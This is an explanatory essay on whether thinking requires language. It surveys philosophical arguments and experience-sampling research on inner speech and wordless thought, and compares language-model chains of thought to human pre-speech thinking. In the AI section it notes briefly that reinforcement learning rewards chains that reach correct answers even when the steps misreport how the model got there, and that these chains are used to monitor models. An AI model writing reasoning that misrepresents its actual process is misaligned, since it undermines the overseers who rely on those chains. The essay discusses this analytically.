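# Does thinking require language? Wordless thought in people and chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

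## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Philosophers have long asked whether thinking requires language, and psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists now study the question by experiment. Views range from the claim that thinking is using words, silently or aloud, to the claim that people use words only when they have something to tell someone else. In the 2020s, people have also begun to ask the question about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models often write out a series of steps before they answer, and some researchers and commentators compare those steps to what goes on in a person's mind before speaking.

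A person trying to get a sofa through a door looks at both, perhaps turns her hands a little, and sees that the sofa will go through on its back. She then explains this to the friend at the other end. Her explanation is in English, but it is much harder to tell, even for her, whether she used any English to find the solution. Someone else might type the measurements into a language model, which prints a few lines of working and then an answer. She explained her solution after finding it, but the model's working comes before its answer, and a reader may well take that working for the model's equivalent of her looking and turning her hands.

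### Four questions about people

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, define thought as a person's knowledge of the world and reasoning over that knowledge, including making inferences and predictions. They define language as whatever supports the ability to produce and interpret meaningfully structured sequences of words. Neither definition mentions consciousness, but "Do people think in words?" can be a question about either what thinking is like for the thinker or what the mind needs in order to think. The two answers may differ, because words could run through a person's head without contributing to her thinking, and her linguistic machinery could be at work without her noticing any words.

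The question "does thinking require language?" covers several claims about what the mind needs, which Fedorenko and colleagues sort along four dimensions. One is scope. Some writers hold that all thought needs language, or at least all propositional thought, which is thought that something is the case (for example, that the door is too narrow). Others make the claim only for certain kinds of thinking. The claims also differ in how important language is said to be. Without it, a person might be unable to do a task at all, or might just do it more slowly and with more mistakes.

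Claims that thinking requires language also differ in when they say language is needed. A child might need language to acquire an ability but not to use it later, or adults might still need language every time they use the ability. Finally, the claims differ in which features of language matter. Some concern features common to all natural languages (the languages people speak, write or sign), such as words and grammar. Others concern features that vary between languages, such as whether a language has a word for a given concept or marks a given distinction in its grammar.

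Where a claim falls on these dimensions determines what evidence can count against it. An adult who loses her language to a stroke but can still do algebra is a counterexample to the claim that algebra needs language in a mature brain, but not to the claim that she needed language to learn it, because she had language then. If people solve a puzzle more slowly while repeating a word aloud, language may help with the puzzle, but the slowing doesn't show that they need language to solve it. Studying a community whose language has no word for "seven" can help test whether number words matter, but since its members have a full language, it can't test whether thought needs words and grammar at all.

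Fedorenko and colleagues point out that the most sweeping claims are the easiest to refute, since a single form of thought without language is enough. They conclude that no form of thinking tested so far in adults requires language. Defenders of a narrower claim have to specify which kinds of thinking they mean, ideally by naming a task that uses them. Those who claim only that language helps thinking also have to separate the effect of language from that of other symbols. Someone who sees nine objects can remember the word "nine" instead of the whole array, which is far easier. But the numeral "9" works just as well, and Fedorenko and colleagues say they count it as a symbol outside language. So when a label makes a task easier, the benefit may come from having any symbol at all, rather than from a language such as English or Japanese.

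### Inner speech, unsymbolized thinking and the language of thought

Inner speech is the experience of silently saying words to oneself. Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, describes it as a silent conversation with the self that many people report, and notes that it can have an accent and a tone of voice or be abbreviated, with little or no sense of sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) defines it more formally as a mental phenomenon that is "keyed to" a natural language and often available to introspection. An episode is keyed to a language if it either occurs in that language or represents its words, as a recording represents a speech.

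That definition leaves open how inner speech relates to thought. Philosophers have given three answers, which can be combined. Inner speech may express a thought that already exists. It may help someone think, as when a person doing arithmetic in her head repeats "six" to herself to remember the digit she has to carry. Or an episode of inner speech may, at least sometimes, itself be a thought.

The first answer fits well with an influential theory of how people talk. According to the psychologist Willem Levelt, a speaker starts from a "message" whose structure is conceptual but not linguistic, and several stages of processing then turn it into a sentence. People who speak of pre-communication thinking have something like this message in mind. They mean the thinking a person does before, and apart from, putting it into words for someone else. The boundary between this thinking and speaking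 may not be sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's view that a thought can become more precise while the speaker is producing the sentence. Pre-communication thinking also need not be wordless, since a person may rehearse a matter in inner speech before telling anyone about it.

Some people report thoughts with no words in them. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, use that name for the experience of an explicit, definite thought without words, images or any other symbols. Their cases come from people who described what they were experiencing just before a beeper sounded at random. One of them, whom they call Abigail, was wondering whether her friend Julio would be driving his car or his pickup truck that afternoon. Her thought was specifically about Julio and about whether he would take the car or the truck, but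 she didn't experience the words "Julio" or "truck", or a picture of either. Hurlburt and Akhter say that this describes Abigail's experience and implies nothing about the process underneath, so their claim leaves open whether words were present in her mind too faintly to notice.

The language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived in 1975, proposes that this underlying process takes place in a mental language. Its supporters often call the language Mentalese. Mentalese would have words that combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence would depend on its words and their arrangement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a thinker has one mental sentence that means whales are mammals and another that means Moby Dick is a whale. She infers that Moby Dick is a mammal by transforming these into a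 third sentence with that meaning.

Mentalese is different from natural languages such as English. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, compare it to a computer's machine language. It presumably has no sounds, nobody learns it at school, and infants and other animals may have a Mentalese too. It counts as a language because of its structure. Porot and Mandelbaum observe that one can remove "red" from the phrase "a red dog" and leave the rest intact, but one can't do the same with the colour in a picture of a red dog, because the same patch of the picture carries both colour and shape. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the popular summary of the theory, that thoughts are sentences in the head, as both helpful and misleading, because sentences can exist in many media and in symbolic codes as well as in natural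 languages.

Confusing the two leads to bad arguments. If an adult reasons well after losing all her English, that does not count against Mentalese, because on that theory she was never reasoning in English. If psychologists find sentence-like structure in babies' thinking, that does not support the view that people think in words, because the babies have no words. Abigail's wordless moment is also compatible with Mentalese, since she could have been thinking in it without experiencing anything she would call a word.

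### What a language model does, and what it writes

A language model is a large mathematical function fitted to enormous amounts of text. It takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for each possible continuation. It works in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "sofa" might be one token and "unsymbolized" three or four.

The software first turns each token of the text into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, and each layer updates the list at each position using the lists at earlier positions. The list at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. It is "hidden" because it lies between the input and the output, but researchers with access to the model can record it. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary,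 and the software picks one. That completes one forward pass. The software then adds the new token to the text and begins the next pass, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. Later passes can also draw on hidden states from earlier positions, so the model carries forward more than the printed words.

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes as intermediate steps before its final answer. Suppose that the sofa is 210 cm long, 95 cm deep and 80 cm high, and that the door is 85 cm wide and 200 cm high. An invented but typical chain would be:

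> The sofa has to go in lengthwise, so only its depth and height matter. On its feet it is 95 cm wide, which is too wide for the 85 cm door. If I turn it on its back, it is 80 cm wide and 95 cm high. The door is 200 cm high, so it fits.

The answer follows: yes, if you tip it onto its back.

Chains of this sort first became popular through prompting, when users found that models solved more problems if asked to go step by step. Today's reasoning models produce much longer chains, which they learn to write in training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The model earns the reward when its chain leads to a successful outcome, which does not by itself require the steps to be a true account of how the model got there.

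### Four parts of the comparison

As early as 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation's blog post *Thinking Out Loud, or Talking in Your Head?* linked the success of step-by-step prompting to the human inner monologue. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) makes a more careful comparison, about reasoning models whose chains the user may never see. It likens these chains to the processes people report when they reflect on their own thoughts and feelings. The further claim that a chain resembles the thinking a person does before she communicates has four parts, which researchers can test separately.

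*Medium* concerns whether the thinking is in words. A chain of thought is in words by definition, while the hidden states behind it are lists of numbers. People may think in words at one moment and without them the next. A chain of thought looks something like inner speech but nothing like Abigail's wordless wondering. The comparison therefore depends on how much of people's thinking is verbal, so the evidence on people has to come before the evidence on models.

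*Causal role* concerns whether the words help produce the thought or answer. Researchers can test this in a model by deleting or altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes, and in a person by keeping her speech busy and checking whether she does worse. If inner speech only expresses thoughts that are already complete, it plays little part in reaching them, though it seems to play a real part in the case of the carried "six". Even then, something other than the monologue has to select each of its words, and the same is true of a chain and its tokens.

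*Completeness* is whether the text contains all the work. A chain can make a real difference to the answer and still leave out most of the computation. In the sofa example, the question "What about on its back?" appears without any account of how the option of tipping the sofa came up. People's accounts of their own thinking may be just as incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) contrasts the brain's many parallel processes with the single sequential story that people experience. If that is right, an incomplete chain can still be like human thinking, but neither the chain nor the story people experience should be treated as a full explanation. Researchers use *faithfulness* to mean how far a chain reports what actually led the model to its answer, which involves both causal role and completeness.

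*Audience* concerns whether a reader shapes the text. The instructions to the friend with the sofa were meant for that friend, and they left out the options that failed. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) used a scheme from education to sort the steps that reasoning models write by the kind of mental work involved. Steps that evaluate something made up 18.8% of the chains that the models wrote before answering, but only 5.4% of the worked solutions in their final answers. Nearly three quarters of the steps in those solutions recalled facts or applied a method. The paper likens the earlier chains to thinking aloud. The comparison is reasonable in that the chains are clearly less tidy than the solutions, but this does not establish that they are free of any reader's influence. Models learn to write from text that people mostly wrote for each other,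 and, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* points out, chains of thought have become one of the main things people look at when they monitor a model.

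## Philosophers' arguments for and against thought without language

Philosophers argued about whether people think in words long before anyone could test it. In Plato's dialogue *Sophist*, a visitor says that thinking is a conversation the soul has with itself. According to Kompa's *Inner Speech and ‘Pure’ Thought* (2023), Plato seems to have meant a conversation in a natural language, whereas St Augustine believed that people think in a mental language unlike any they speak.

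Plato's remark is more a description than an argument, but it suggests one. People who attend to their own thinking notice silent talk, so thinking must be silent talk. This doesn't follow, because they might notice the talk and miss everything else. Kompa also reports an objection from the philosopher Edouard Machery. Whether thought is linguistic depends on its vehicles, meaning whatever in the mind carries a thought's content, and people can't observe these by introspection. Similarly, a radio listener knows what the announcer said but can't tell from the words whether the signal came by cable or through the air. Later philosophers therefore looked for reasons why thought, or some kind of thought, would be impossible without language.

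### Belief and the idea of being wrong

Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with language can have beliefs. In his essay *Thought and Talk*, Davidson (1975) discusses a dog, borrowed from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, that chases a squirrel through the woods and ends up barking at the wrong tree. Most people would happily say that the dog believes the squirrel is in that tree. Davidson's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

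1. A creature can have beliefs only if it understands that a belief can be mistaken, which means that it must have the concept of belief.
2. A creature can get that concept only by interpreting what others say.
3. So only a creature with language can have beliefs.

The second premise is somewhat plausible. If two people say different things about where the squirrel went, each has a reason to distinguish how things are from how someone believes them to be. Davidson thinks that only such exchanges would force anyone to make this distinction.

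Davidson's claim covers beliefs, desires and other attitudes to propositions, but it does not imply that people think in words. Roskies (2015) explains in *Thought, Language, and Inner Speech* that Davidson is concerned with whether the thinker is a language user, and much less with the medium in which she thinks. Because Abigail speaks English, her wordless thought about Julio's truck is consistent with his claim.

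The problem with the argument is the phrase "concept of belief", which Roskies reads in three ways in *Davidson on Believers*. It could mean a full understanding that people can have false beliefs, the ability to attribute mental states to others, or just a sense that the world is independent of oneself. She argues that on each reading, research on children or animals makes one of the premises false. On the full reading, a three-year-old who talks but has not yet grasped false belief would have no beliefs at all, which is hard to accept. On the weakest reading, it is unclear why a creature would need speech to have the concept. All the premises look true only if the phrase changes its meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. Roskies accepts that her objection depends on the experiments behind it, and she mentioned in 2015 that unpublished work by the psychologist Susan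 Carey questioned how to interpret some of them.

Davidson's own theory of mind also seems to support the claim that the dog thinks. He held that a creature has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour, assuming it is rational. The barking makes good sense if the dog wants the squirrel and thinks that it is up there. Roskies points out that Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who kept silent, so he needs some separate reason to ignore what the dog does. Montminy argues in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that even if Davidson's reasons are sound, they show at most that a thinker must be capable of communicating with others. A creature that had spent its whole life alone might still have that capacity.

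### Thinking about one's own thoughts

José Luis Bermúdez makes a narrower claim. In his 2003 book *Thinking without Words*, he accepts that creatures without language can think, but argues that they cannot think about thoughts. Suppose that the woman with the sofa concludes that it will go through on its back, and then wonders whether her measurements really support that conclusion. She is now thinking about a thought and the evidence for it. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez’s view on inner speech*, set out his argument in nine steps, which come down to these:

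1. To think consciously about a thought, a person must have it in mind in a form that she is conscious of.
2. That form must show how the thought is built up from its parts.
3. The only forms she could be conscious of are images and language.
4. Images don't show how a thought is built up.
5. Sentences of Mentalese might, but nobody is conscious of them.
6. So she needs a sentence of a natural language.

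The sentence will usually be in inner speech, though Bermúdez allows that she could say it aloud or write it down. He makes the same claim about consciously working out what someone else believes.

Bernués and Jorba object to the third step, arguing that people report unsymbolized thoughts and can go on to think about them. People who take part in Hurlburt's interviews do examine such thoughts at length, but they do so in conversation. Bermúdez could reply that they begin to examine the thought only once they have put it into words.

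Experiments give a more direct test. Bernués and Jorba cite a 1981 study by Evans and Brooks, who asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from premises such as "If it is not a triangle, then it is not red." Some had to repeat a counting sequence aloud while they reasoned, which should have interfered with inner speech. They did no worse than the others and answered faster. Bernués and Jorba consider the experimental evidence on this kind of thinking conclusive, but that seems too strong. The problems in this study were sentences, so the experimenters had already supplied what Bermúdez says a thinker needs.

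Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus avoided this difficulty in 2011 by using silent cartoons. Adults watched a cartoon up to a moment of suspense and chose the more plausible of two endings, while repeating every word they heard through headphones. Repeating the words made them worse at the task in general but did not specifically harm their ability to take a character's beliefs into account. This is better evidence against Bermúdez, but it is not decisive, because his claim is about conscious attribution of beliefs, and a person can consciously choose an ending without consciously thinking "she believes the box is empty."

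Young children provide another test, because psychologists usually say that inner speech begins at about six or seven. Gardier and Geurten gave a memory test to children aged between two and a half and four and a half. After each answer, the child showed how sure she was by pointing to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character, and she could ask for a clue if she thought she was wrong. Bernués and Jorba take the children to be thinking consciously about their own thoughts without inner speech. They admit that children in such studies might talk to themselves aloud, but this would support Bermúdez's view only if the children put into words the thought they were judging.

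### Conscious reasoning as rehearsed speech

Peter Carruthers gives inner speech a central role in conscious reasoning because he assumes that people can be conscious only of things in a sensory form, such as what they see, hear or imagine. A judgement such as "the meeting is on Tuesday" has no look or sound of its own, but a silent sentence has a kind of sound and can express the judgement. In his view, people therefore reason consciously by rehearsing speech and other mental images, while unconscious processes carry out much of the reasoning.

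He also holds that the silent sentence comes from a prediction. When a person plans to say something, her brain predicts how it will sound, and if she doesn't say it, she experiences the prediction as inner speech. Kompa asks why the brain would predict the sound of a sentence that the person never meant to say aloud, and what it could compare the prediction with when no sound follows.

In 1998 Carruthers wrote that an imagined sentence can itself be a conscious thought if it functions as one. If "The world is getting warmer" runs through someone's head and leads him to decide to walk to work, that sentence is his thought. In Carruthers's later work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the sentence instead expresses a judgement, and the person first learns that he has made that judgement by hearing the sentence. Carruthers has also suggested that sentences help the mind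 combine information from separate systems, since a single sentence can join the output of several. Kompa doubts that a sensory form would suit this task and thinks something more abstract might do it better.

Carruthers's argument relies heavily on the assumption that only sensory things can be conscious. If Abigail really was conscious of a definite thought without words or images, that assumption is false. Sampled reports like hers therefore matter a good deal to his argument, but not to Davidson's.

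### Language as an instrument of thought

Noam Chomsky and linguists who follow him hold that language is primarily an instrument of thought, and that communication is a secondary use. Asoulin defends this view in *Language as an instrument of thought*. He argues that the mechanisms of language make the mind's computations efficient even where this makes communication harder, which we wouldn't expect if language were mainly for communication. One of Chomsky's examples is the question "Which book did you say Mary read?" Speakers pronounce "which book" only once, at the start, although it is also the object of "read". This saves the speaker some work, but the listener has to figure out where the phrase belongs.

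Asoulin uses "language" to mean the mechanisms that make languages such as English and Italian possible, not the languages themselves. He says that thought does not need language and that animals think in complex ways. But he sees little evidence that their thinking has two features of human thought, which he credits to the mechanisms of language. People can form endlessly many new thoughts from a limited stock of parts, and anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog.

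Even if he is right about efficiency, a system that is bad for communication need not be good for thinking. It might be efficient because efficient systems need fewer resources to run. Asoulin also says that nothing in biology has a function except relative to some explanation. The heart is a pump when we explain circulation, but its thumping matters more when we explain how doctors make certain diagnoses. By that standard, language could be for thought in one theory and for communication in another.

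In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull (2024) makes the bolder claim that putting a thought into words creates the thought. He quotes the line "How can I know what I think till I see what I say?" Fedorenko and colleagues rely heavily on people who still reason well after brain damage has taken their language. Watumull replies that such cases test only performance (what people can do with language) and not competence (their underlying knowledge of it). He notes that some people with normal language can't read, even though humans can't have evolved a separate faculty for reading. So a patient who can no longer use words might still have the underlying system and be thinking with it.

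This is possible, but without a way to tell when a patient has lost the competence itself, no patient could count as evidence against the theory. Watumull seems to accept this, since he writes that no psychological or neurobiological experiment can falsify what people find through introspection about creating and articulating thoughts. He is more convincing when he says that a person who reports no inner voice may still be using language unconsciously.

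Watumull also uses "language" very broadly, to include music and mathematics, with notes or numbers in place of words. He describes it as effectively a "language of thought". In that sense, a patient who can do algebra but not speak is still using language. Fedorenko and colleagues define language in terms of words, though Watumull complains that they never define it. Much of the dispute is therefore about which of these two definitions of "language" to use.

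### Learning a first language

Fodor's best-known argument for Mentalese starts from how children learn to talk:

1. To learn what a word means, a child forms hypotheses about its meaning and tests them against what she hears.
2. She must frame these hypotheses in some medium that can already express what the word means.
3. That medium can't be the language she is learning, since she doesn't know it yet.
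4. So she already has an inner language in which to think.

A child learning the word "dog" might guess that it applies to dogs, to all animals or to anything brown. To make the first guess, she must already have a way to represent dogs. If this argument works, children think before they have any natural language.

Critics reply that Fodor's argument makes far too many concepts innate. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn the word "carburettor" without already having the concept of a carburettor, or at least the simpler concepts from which to build it. The concept of a bachelor may be built this way, since "bachelor" means roughly "unmarried man". But Fodor argued that very few words have such definitions, and he was willing to accept that most of the concepts behind ordinary words are innate. Many of his readers took this as a sign that one of his premises was wrong.

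The first premise is the most doubtful. Kompa points to research on how children pick up statistical patterns in speech, and to theories that they learn a language from how people around them use it. Fodor presented Mentalese as the best explanation of how children learn a language, so a good rival explanation weakens his case. These rival explanations still assume that children can notice, remember and sort things before they can talk. Some thinking, in a broad sense, would then come before language, but it might not have a sentence-like structure.

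### Ambiguous sentences and missing words

"Anna saw the man with the telescope" can mean that Anna used a telescope or that the man had one. Someone who says it silently to himself normally means only one of these, and doesn't have to work out which. Because the sentence allows both meanings, his thought can't just be the sentence.

The argument succeeds against the view that a thought is a string of silent words. But a follower of Chomsky can reply that a sentence includes its grammatical structure. In "saw the man with the telescope", "with the telescope" goes with "saw" in one structure and with "the man" in the other, and the thinker has only one of these structures in mind. Likewise, "bank" can count as two words that sound alike.

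The linguist Ray Jackendoff uses a harder example in his half of *An Exchange on Linguistic Accounts of Inner Speech* (Jackendoff and Lobina, 2020). One waiter says to another, "The ham sandwich over in the corner wants more coffee." The speaker means the person who ordered the ham sandwich, or perhaps the person who is eating it, and he needn't have decided which. No word in the sentence stands for that person, and choosing between two grammatical structures wouldn't add such a word.

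According to Bernués and Jorba, the philosophers Fernando Martínez-Manrique and Agustín Vicente used this sort of case against Bermúdez. They argued that if a sentence doesn't determine which thought it expresses, holding the sentence in mind isn't enough to hold the thought in mind. Bermúdez answers that unconscious processes determine the meaning, so the thinker is aware of a sentence whose meaning is already fixed.

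Bernués and Jorba think this answer leads to a dilemma. If unconscious processes can settle the meaning, then the single word "supermarket!" should work as well as "I need to go to the supermarket before it closes", and it is unclear why Bermúdez considers such fragments poor tools. If the words themselves have to show the structure of the thought, ordinary sentences may be too imprecise. People would need something closer to a logician's "for every x, if x has the property y", and few people talk to themselves like that. Bermúdez might say that unconscious processes fix what a thought means, while the words make its parts conscious, but Bernués and Jorba do not find this distinction in his reply.

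Jackendoff also appeals to the experience of having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person has the meaning in mind but can't find the sound. She can tell she has the meaning because, when a friend suggests "salacious", she knows at once that it's wrong. So a person can have a meaning in mind without having the sound of the word.

The conclusion is hard to reject, but it applies only to the sound of words. In Levelt's theory of speaking, the speaker retrieves a word's grammatical properties before its sound, so the person who is stuck may already have retrieved that part of the word. She is also missing only one word and may have the rest of her thought in words.

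### Speech that turns inward

Several writers argue that inner speech plays a real part in thinking, without claiming that all thinking needs it. Most of them were influenced by the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who wrote in the 1930s. He argued that children first use speech with other people, then talk to themselves aloud, for instance while working on a puzzle, and eventually do so silently. They learn to direct themselves with speech, as they had earlier directed others or been directed by them.

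Vygotsky thought that speech also becomes abbreviated as it turns inward, since a person talking to herself already knows the subject and can leave most of it unsaid. At the extreme, he wrote, "in inner speech words die as they bring forth thought", and what remains is close to thinking in pure meanings. Expressing such a thought to someone else takes more than saying it aloud.

This makes it harder to say where speech stops and wordless thought begins. Kompa draws the line early. She defines inner speaking as any mental episode that engages the speech production system at least as far as choosing a concept that has a word and retrieving the grammatical properties of that word. It need not have any sound or even be conscious. She then argues:

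1. Having a thought either engages these first two stages or doesn't.
2. If it does, it is inner speaking, by definition.
3. If it doesn't, the thought has no grammatical structure and uses no word-based concepts, because the speech system is where the mind handles these.
4. So a thought is either inner speaking or lacks these linguistic features.

Her argument depends heavily on her definition. Under it, Abigail's thought about Julio could count as inner speaking even though she experienced no words. Anyone who thinks inner speech must have a sound will reject the second step. Fodor would reject the third, since he thinks Mentalese has a grammar and meanings of its own. Kompa replies that children learn to argue and answer questions in a natural language, so switching to another language for private reasoning would be wasteful. That may be so, but her reply assumes children weren't already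 thinking in Mentalese before they learned to talk.

Kompa's argument from how people make decisions is more persuasive. In an example from the philosopher Keith Frankish, a man silently asks himself whether he wants to go to a party, and it occurs to him that Henry will be there. He then asks himself whether he wants to see Henry, realises that Henry will want to talk about budget cuts, and decides to stay at home. Each question gives him a smaller problem that he can solve easily. The words help him make the decision, rather than just report one he had already made. Still, something has to produce the first question, and Kompa admits that nobody can yet explain how inner speech starts. She accepts that images, feelings and other wordless processes may come before it.

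Jackendoff thinks a sentence links a pattern of sounds, a grammatical structure and a meaning. In his view, people are conscious only of the sounds and a feeling that they mean something, while reasoning takes place in the unconscious meanings. The sounds give a person a "handle" on a thought, so that she can recall it, question it or compare it with another. He even thinks people need this conscious support for some important concepts, including those of the number system.

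His theory explains why inner speech can seem so important to thinking even though the reasoning happens elsewhere. It fits less well with unsymbolized thinking. Jackendoff can allow that someone has a vague feeling of meaning without words, but Abigail said she was conscious of exactly what she was wondering.

### Which arguments experiments can check

The ambiguity argument depends on what sentences mean, so it doesn't require experiments. Most of the other positions imply something researchers can look for, though some tests bear on the claim more directly than others.

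| Position | What it predicts | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Creatures that never acquire language have no beliefs | Study animals and infants, after agreeing on what behaviour would show a belief |
| Bermúdez | People can't consciously assess a thought without a sentence for it | Keep speech busy during tasks that supply no sentences |
| Carruthers | No conscious thought lacks a sensory form | Collect careful reports of experience, if such reports are reliable |
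| Fodor | Infants can represent what words mean before learning them | Test infants' concepts before they talk |
| Vygotsky | Children talk to themselves aloud before they do so silently | Follow children's self-talk as they grow up |
| Kompa | Thoughts with grammatical structure use the speech production system | Study people with language loss, and scan healthy people as they think |
| Jackendoff | Without inner speech, people can still reason but have more trouble holding and comparing thoughts | Keep speech busy and compare different kinds of task |

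Brain scans alone can't settle whether thinking requires language. Roskies points out that language areas might be active during thinking just because thoughts tend to trigger inner speech. If a scan showed no activity there, the signal might have been too weak to detect, or the brain might also process language outside the areas that usually respond to it. Scans are more informative when combined with evidence from people who have lost the use of their language areas.

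## What people report when their thoughts are sampled

Several of the philosophers' arguments, especially Carruthers's, depend on whether people ever have a definite thought without words or images. Asking people how they think doesn't settle this. Someone who answers "in words" is summing up thousands of mostly forgotten moments, and she may just be repeating a common belief about thinking. If she watches herself think to find out, she changes what she is watching. To reduce both problems, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed descriptive experience sampling, the beeper method that produced Abigail's report.

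### From the beep to the interview

Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The participant carries a beeper through her normal day. It sounds at random, so neither she nor the researchers choose the moment.
2. When it sounds, she jots down whatever was in her experience just before the beep. She collects about six moments in a day.
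3. Within 24 hours, the researchers interview her about each moment. They don't set out to look for inner speech or anything else in particular.
4. She repeats all this on several more days, typically between three and eight, and gets better at it as she goes.

First interviews often go badly. In a typical one that Hurlburt and colleagues reconstruct, the participant first reports that she was "saying to myself" something. When the interviewer asks for details, she declines to describe the experience, then says she was "thinking" it, then talks about how it might have been, and finally admits she doesn't know. The researchers draw no conclusion about that moment, but they use the conversation to teach her what to notice next time. Most people describe their experience more confidently from the second day on.

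The method takes a lot of time. In *I Didn't Know My Mind Was So Strange Until I Started Listening*, the journalist Phil Jaekl reports making notes on 54 moments and discussing them with Hurlburt in nine interviews of at least an hour each. He also writes that constantly monitoring his mind and taking notes felt like listening to a narration of his thoughts. Random beeps stop people from choosing which moments to report, but people who wear a beeper for weeks may still start to experience their thoughts differently.

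### How often people report words

Hurlburt and Akhter summarise a 2008 study in which Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt used the method to sample ten moments from each of 30 students at a large American state university. Five features each appeared in roughly a quarter of the moments: inner speech, inner seeing (seeing something in imagination), unsymbolized thinking, feelings (emotions) and sensory awareness (attention to a sensation for its own sake, such as the colour of a wall). Unsymbolized thinking appeared in 22% of moments, and Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report*, give 28% for inner speech. The five shares add up to more than 100% because one moment can contain several features.

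The share of moments with unsymbolized thinking ranged from 0% to 80% across the 30 students, and 8 reported none. Each student was sampled at only ten moments, so those who reported none may still have such thoughts at other times. But the students probably did differ in how often they had them. If every student had such thoughts 22% of the time, only two or three of the 30 would probably report none, and a share of 80% would be very unlikely.

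These percentages cover waking life in general, including time spent watching television or walking down a hall. They don't measure how often people use words when they are working something out. Inner speech could occur in 28% of all moments and still be common during reasoning, since students may not spend much of the day reasoning.

Individual cases are more informative about reasoning. One of Hurlburt and colleagues' participants, Brian, was silently repeating "I don't want to go" as he worked out what to tell a friend who was about to call. Charlene, in Hurlburt and Akhter's paper, was planning a statistics lecture and deciding whether to use census data or some made-up data from the previous semester. The census data were real but might take too long to explain. She was weighing this without experiencing any words or images. Both were preparing to say something to other people, so this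 kind of preparation seems to happen sometimes in words and sometimes without them.

### One wordless thought in detail

Hurlburt and Akhter print part of an interview with a woman they call Evelyn, from her second day of sampling. Just before the beep she was on her couch, watching a commercial for NetZero, an internet provider, and wondering how much cheaper it was than Cox Cable. The interviewer asked whether the thought was in words, in pictures or in neither. Evelyn turned up her palms, raised her eyebrows and answered uncertainly that she was just thinking it.

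During the interview, Evelyn worded the thought in at least four ways, from "I wonder how much cheaper that is than Cox Cable?" to "I wonder if it's really that much cheaper?", though the meaning hardly changed. By contrast, participants who report inner speech soon become confident about the exact words and repeat them more consistently. The interviewer also gave Evelyn an easy chance to change her account by asking whether she had been noticing the mug, a heavy crystal one that she likes to hold, but she didn't change it.

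Evelyn's thought was definite even without words. She was comparing the prices, not the speeds, of two particular companies, one of which the commercial hadn't mentioned. A half-formed sentence would also normally have some of its words, in order. Another participant, Benito, was watching two men carry bricks and wondering whether they would drop them. If he had said this to himself, he would have mentioned the men before the dropping, but the whole thought came at once.

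Participants also don't usually confuse these thoughts with emotions. Dorothy was dragging her feet down a hall and thinking something like "Pick up your feet—it sounds like an old lady", but without the words. She could easily tell this thought apart from feeling tired and from hearing her feet scuff the carpet. New participants sometimes call a wordless thought a "feeling". Hurlburt and Akhter explain that these participants are using the word broadly to mean an inward impression, often because they are reluctant to say "thinking" when there are no words.

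Dorothy said her thought was closer to "pick up your feet" than to "I should pick up my feet," which is oddly precise for a thought without words. Perhaps wordless thoughts can differ in this way because a command and a judgement about what one ought to do mean different things. Or her speech system may have already started to build a sentence without her experiencing any of it. Dorothy also reported a second wordless thought at the same moment, about throwing her dirty clothes on the pile. Nobody can say two sentences at once, so her report counts slightly against this second explanation. But as Hurlburt and Akhter allow, the underlying processes might alternate too quickly for her to notice.

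### Why questionnaires give higher figures

When people fill in a questionnaire instead of wearing a beeper, they report much more inner speech. Heavey and colleagues asked 260 students how often they talked to themselves in their inner voice, and what portion of their inner experience was inner speech. The students answered each question by marking a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The students also answered similar pairs of questions about the other four features.

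| Feature | Sampling (30 students) | Questionnaire (260 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner speech | 28% | 68.3% |
| Inner seeing | Roughly a quarter | 66.1% |
| Unsymbolized thinking | 22% | 37.8% |
| Feelings | Roughly a quarter | 74.3% |
| Sensory awareness | Roughly a quarter | 61.9% |

The table compares different students, so it can't show on its own that the method caused the gap. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods directly in three studies. The questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as sampling did, and the researchers concluded that the two sets of estimates can't be reconciled.

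Hurlburt's explanation is that many people believe they talk to themselves all the time and answer accordingly. Even when asked about a particular moment, they may say "inner speech" because they have never learned to look more closely. The participant whose first interview broke down would probably have chosen "inner speech" on a questionnaire.

The students' answers to the 2019 questionnaire give some reason to distrust it. The two questions about inner speech were supposed to measure the same thing, but the answers correlated at only 0.33 (a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement). Answers to "How frequently do you talk to yourself in your inner voice?" correlated slightly more, at 0.37, with answers about how frequently students saw things in imagination. Some students may have rated everything highly. The average "portions" of experience they assigned to the five features also add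 up to about 280%, which would mean that a typical moment contained nearly three of them. This is possible, but people who examine single moments report far fewer.

Agreement between questionnaires doesn't show that they are accurate, because both could reflect the same mistaken belief. The Self-Talk Scale, an older questionnaire, gave an average of 67.2% for the same students, almost identical to the 68.3% for inner speech. But it also counts talking aloud, and it asks about particular situations, such as when something has gone wrong.

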